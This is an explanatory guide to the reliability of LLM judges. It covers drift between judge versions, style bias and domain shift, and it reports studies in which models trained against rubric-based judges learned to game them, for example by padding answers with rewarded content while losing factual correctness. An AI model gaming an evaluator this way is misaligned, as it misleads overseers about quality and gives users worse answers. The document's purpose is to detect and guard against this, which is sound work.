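The judges agree on uncertainty handling, but a style effect of 1.0 could easily account for A's lead of 0.5, so the tester can't say that A handles uncertainty better. Rewriting both agents' rationales in the same style and scoring them again would show whether any of the lead remains.

For constraint awareness, the panel's average score responds to planted errors and hardly at all to polish, but the judges often disagree about individual rationales. The tester should report that disagreement, describe A's lead as tentative, and not use the score to approve individual trades.

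The format has no field for whether the controls were sound. This is a serious omission, because the terse rationales in the trading experiment may have scored badly for leaving out required content. A tester can add a line stating who checked the controls and what they found. The verdict may no longer hold if the judge's version, the prompt, the settings, or the kind of text changes, so it should record all of these along with the date.

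### New versions of the judge

Sunkavalli compared older and newer versions of several judges on the same Brazilian essays, which they scored from 0 to 1,000:

| Change of judge | Shift in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and even successive versions of Sonnet shifted in opposite directions. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between scoring two equally good groups of students, the second group would score 133 points lower. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed this false decline on average, and the remaining error was at most about 13 points in most cases.

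To detect a shift, a tester can have the new version score a fixed set of texts and compare the results with the old version's scores. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to catch four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The other, a 19-point shift, needed about 100 essays. The change in an essay's score had a standard deviation of at least 47 points, so with 20 essays the standard error was at least 10.5 points. A 19-point shift is less than two standard errors with 20 essays, but about four with 100 essays and the same standard deviation.

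Testers should save the old scores, because a provider may withdraw the old model, as happened during Sunkavalli's study. *Who Drifted* (2026) explains why the set of rationales should stay fixed. If scores for newly written rationales rise, either the agents or the judge may have changed. In a fixed set, the texts and their human labels stay the same, so a shift in their scores beyond random variation must come from the judge.

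The average alone can miss important changes. The newer Gemma in the study by Zhang and Yang was only slightly harsher on average across ordinary research proposals, but it was 0.80 standard deviations harsher on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. Zhang and Yang recommend asking three questions in order:

| Question | Sign of trouble | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Do scores still distinguish texts? | More than half the texts get the same score, or clean and flawed texts score almost alike | Don't use the new version |
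| Has the order changed? | The versions' rankings differ more than two runs of either version do | Rescore the texts, or keep the old version |
| Has only the overall level changed? | More than 10% of texts move across the cut-off for selection | Calibrate the new scores |

This audit takes about 200 judge calls. Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing some of their data, then applied them unchanged to two later pairs of models. On 48 texts, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations harsher than GPT-5.4, and 12.5% of the texts crossed the cut-off. On the larger pool, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and 33% crossed it. The small audit correctly showed that calibration was needed but underestimated the shift and the percentage of texts that crossed the cut-off.

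None of the three questions covers style. A new version could rank ordinary rationales in the same order as the old one but give more credit for polish, so the tester should also have it rescore the control rationales.

### New texts and systems trained against the rubric

A result may also no longer hold when the judge stays the same but the texts change. Sunkavalli measured judges' severity in standard deviations of human scores and found that it shifted by between −0.84 and +0.42 from the Brazilian essays to the English ones, though the two sets differed in many ways besides language. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate scores shifted severity almost as much, by between −0.79 and +0.41, on the same Brazilian essays. In Zhang and Yang's study, the newer Mistral model gave nearly every research proposal the same score but could distinguish good code from bad. A tester who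 validated a rubric on cryptocurrency trades should therefore test it again before using it for memos about company shares.

Training a system to score well on the rubric changes the texts in a more troublesome way. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

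Training can raise the score by improving quality or by producing more of whatever the judge wrongly rewards. If the judge wrongly rewards disclaimers, the error may hardly matter while few texts contain them, but it matters a great deal once a system has learned to add them everywhere.

The effect can be large even with a capable judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions, using a strong open model to grade its answers against rubrics. Three leading models then compared answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they were given the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they were not.

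When judged on seven-point scales without the rubrics, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded things an answer should contain, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues think this imbalance encouraged longer answers with more claims, though they didn't test that by changing the weights. LLMs also judged the comparisons without rubrics, and may have their own biases.

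When GPT-4o-mini was the grader, its errors also became more common during training. At first, all three leading models rejected 39% of the criteria for which the system had newly earned credit on medical questions, and by the end they rejected 65%. With the stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

A fixed set of texts can't detect this problem, because neither the judge nor the rubric has changed. The tester needs fresh answers from the trained system and a second judge from another model family. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares two such judges every 20 training steps and treats a growing gap between their scores as a sign that the system is exploiting the first judge. New control rationales, both correct and wrong, should also include patterns common in the trained system's answers, such as extra disclaimers.

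Chang and colleagues recommend guarding against trading agents that tailor their writing to a public rubric by keeping some versions of the rubric private and comparing the scores with actual returns when those become available.
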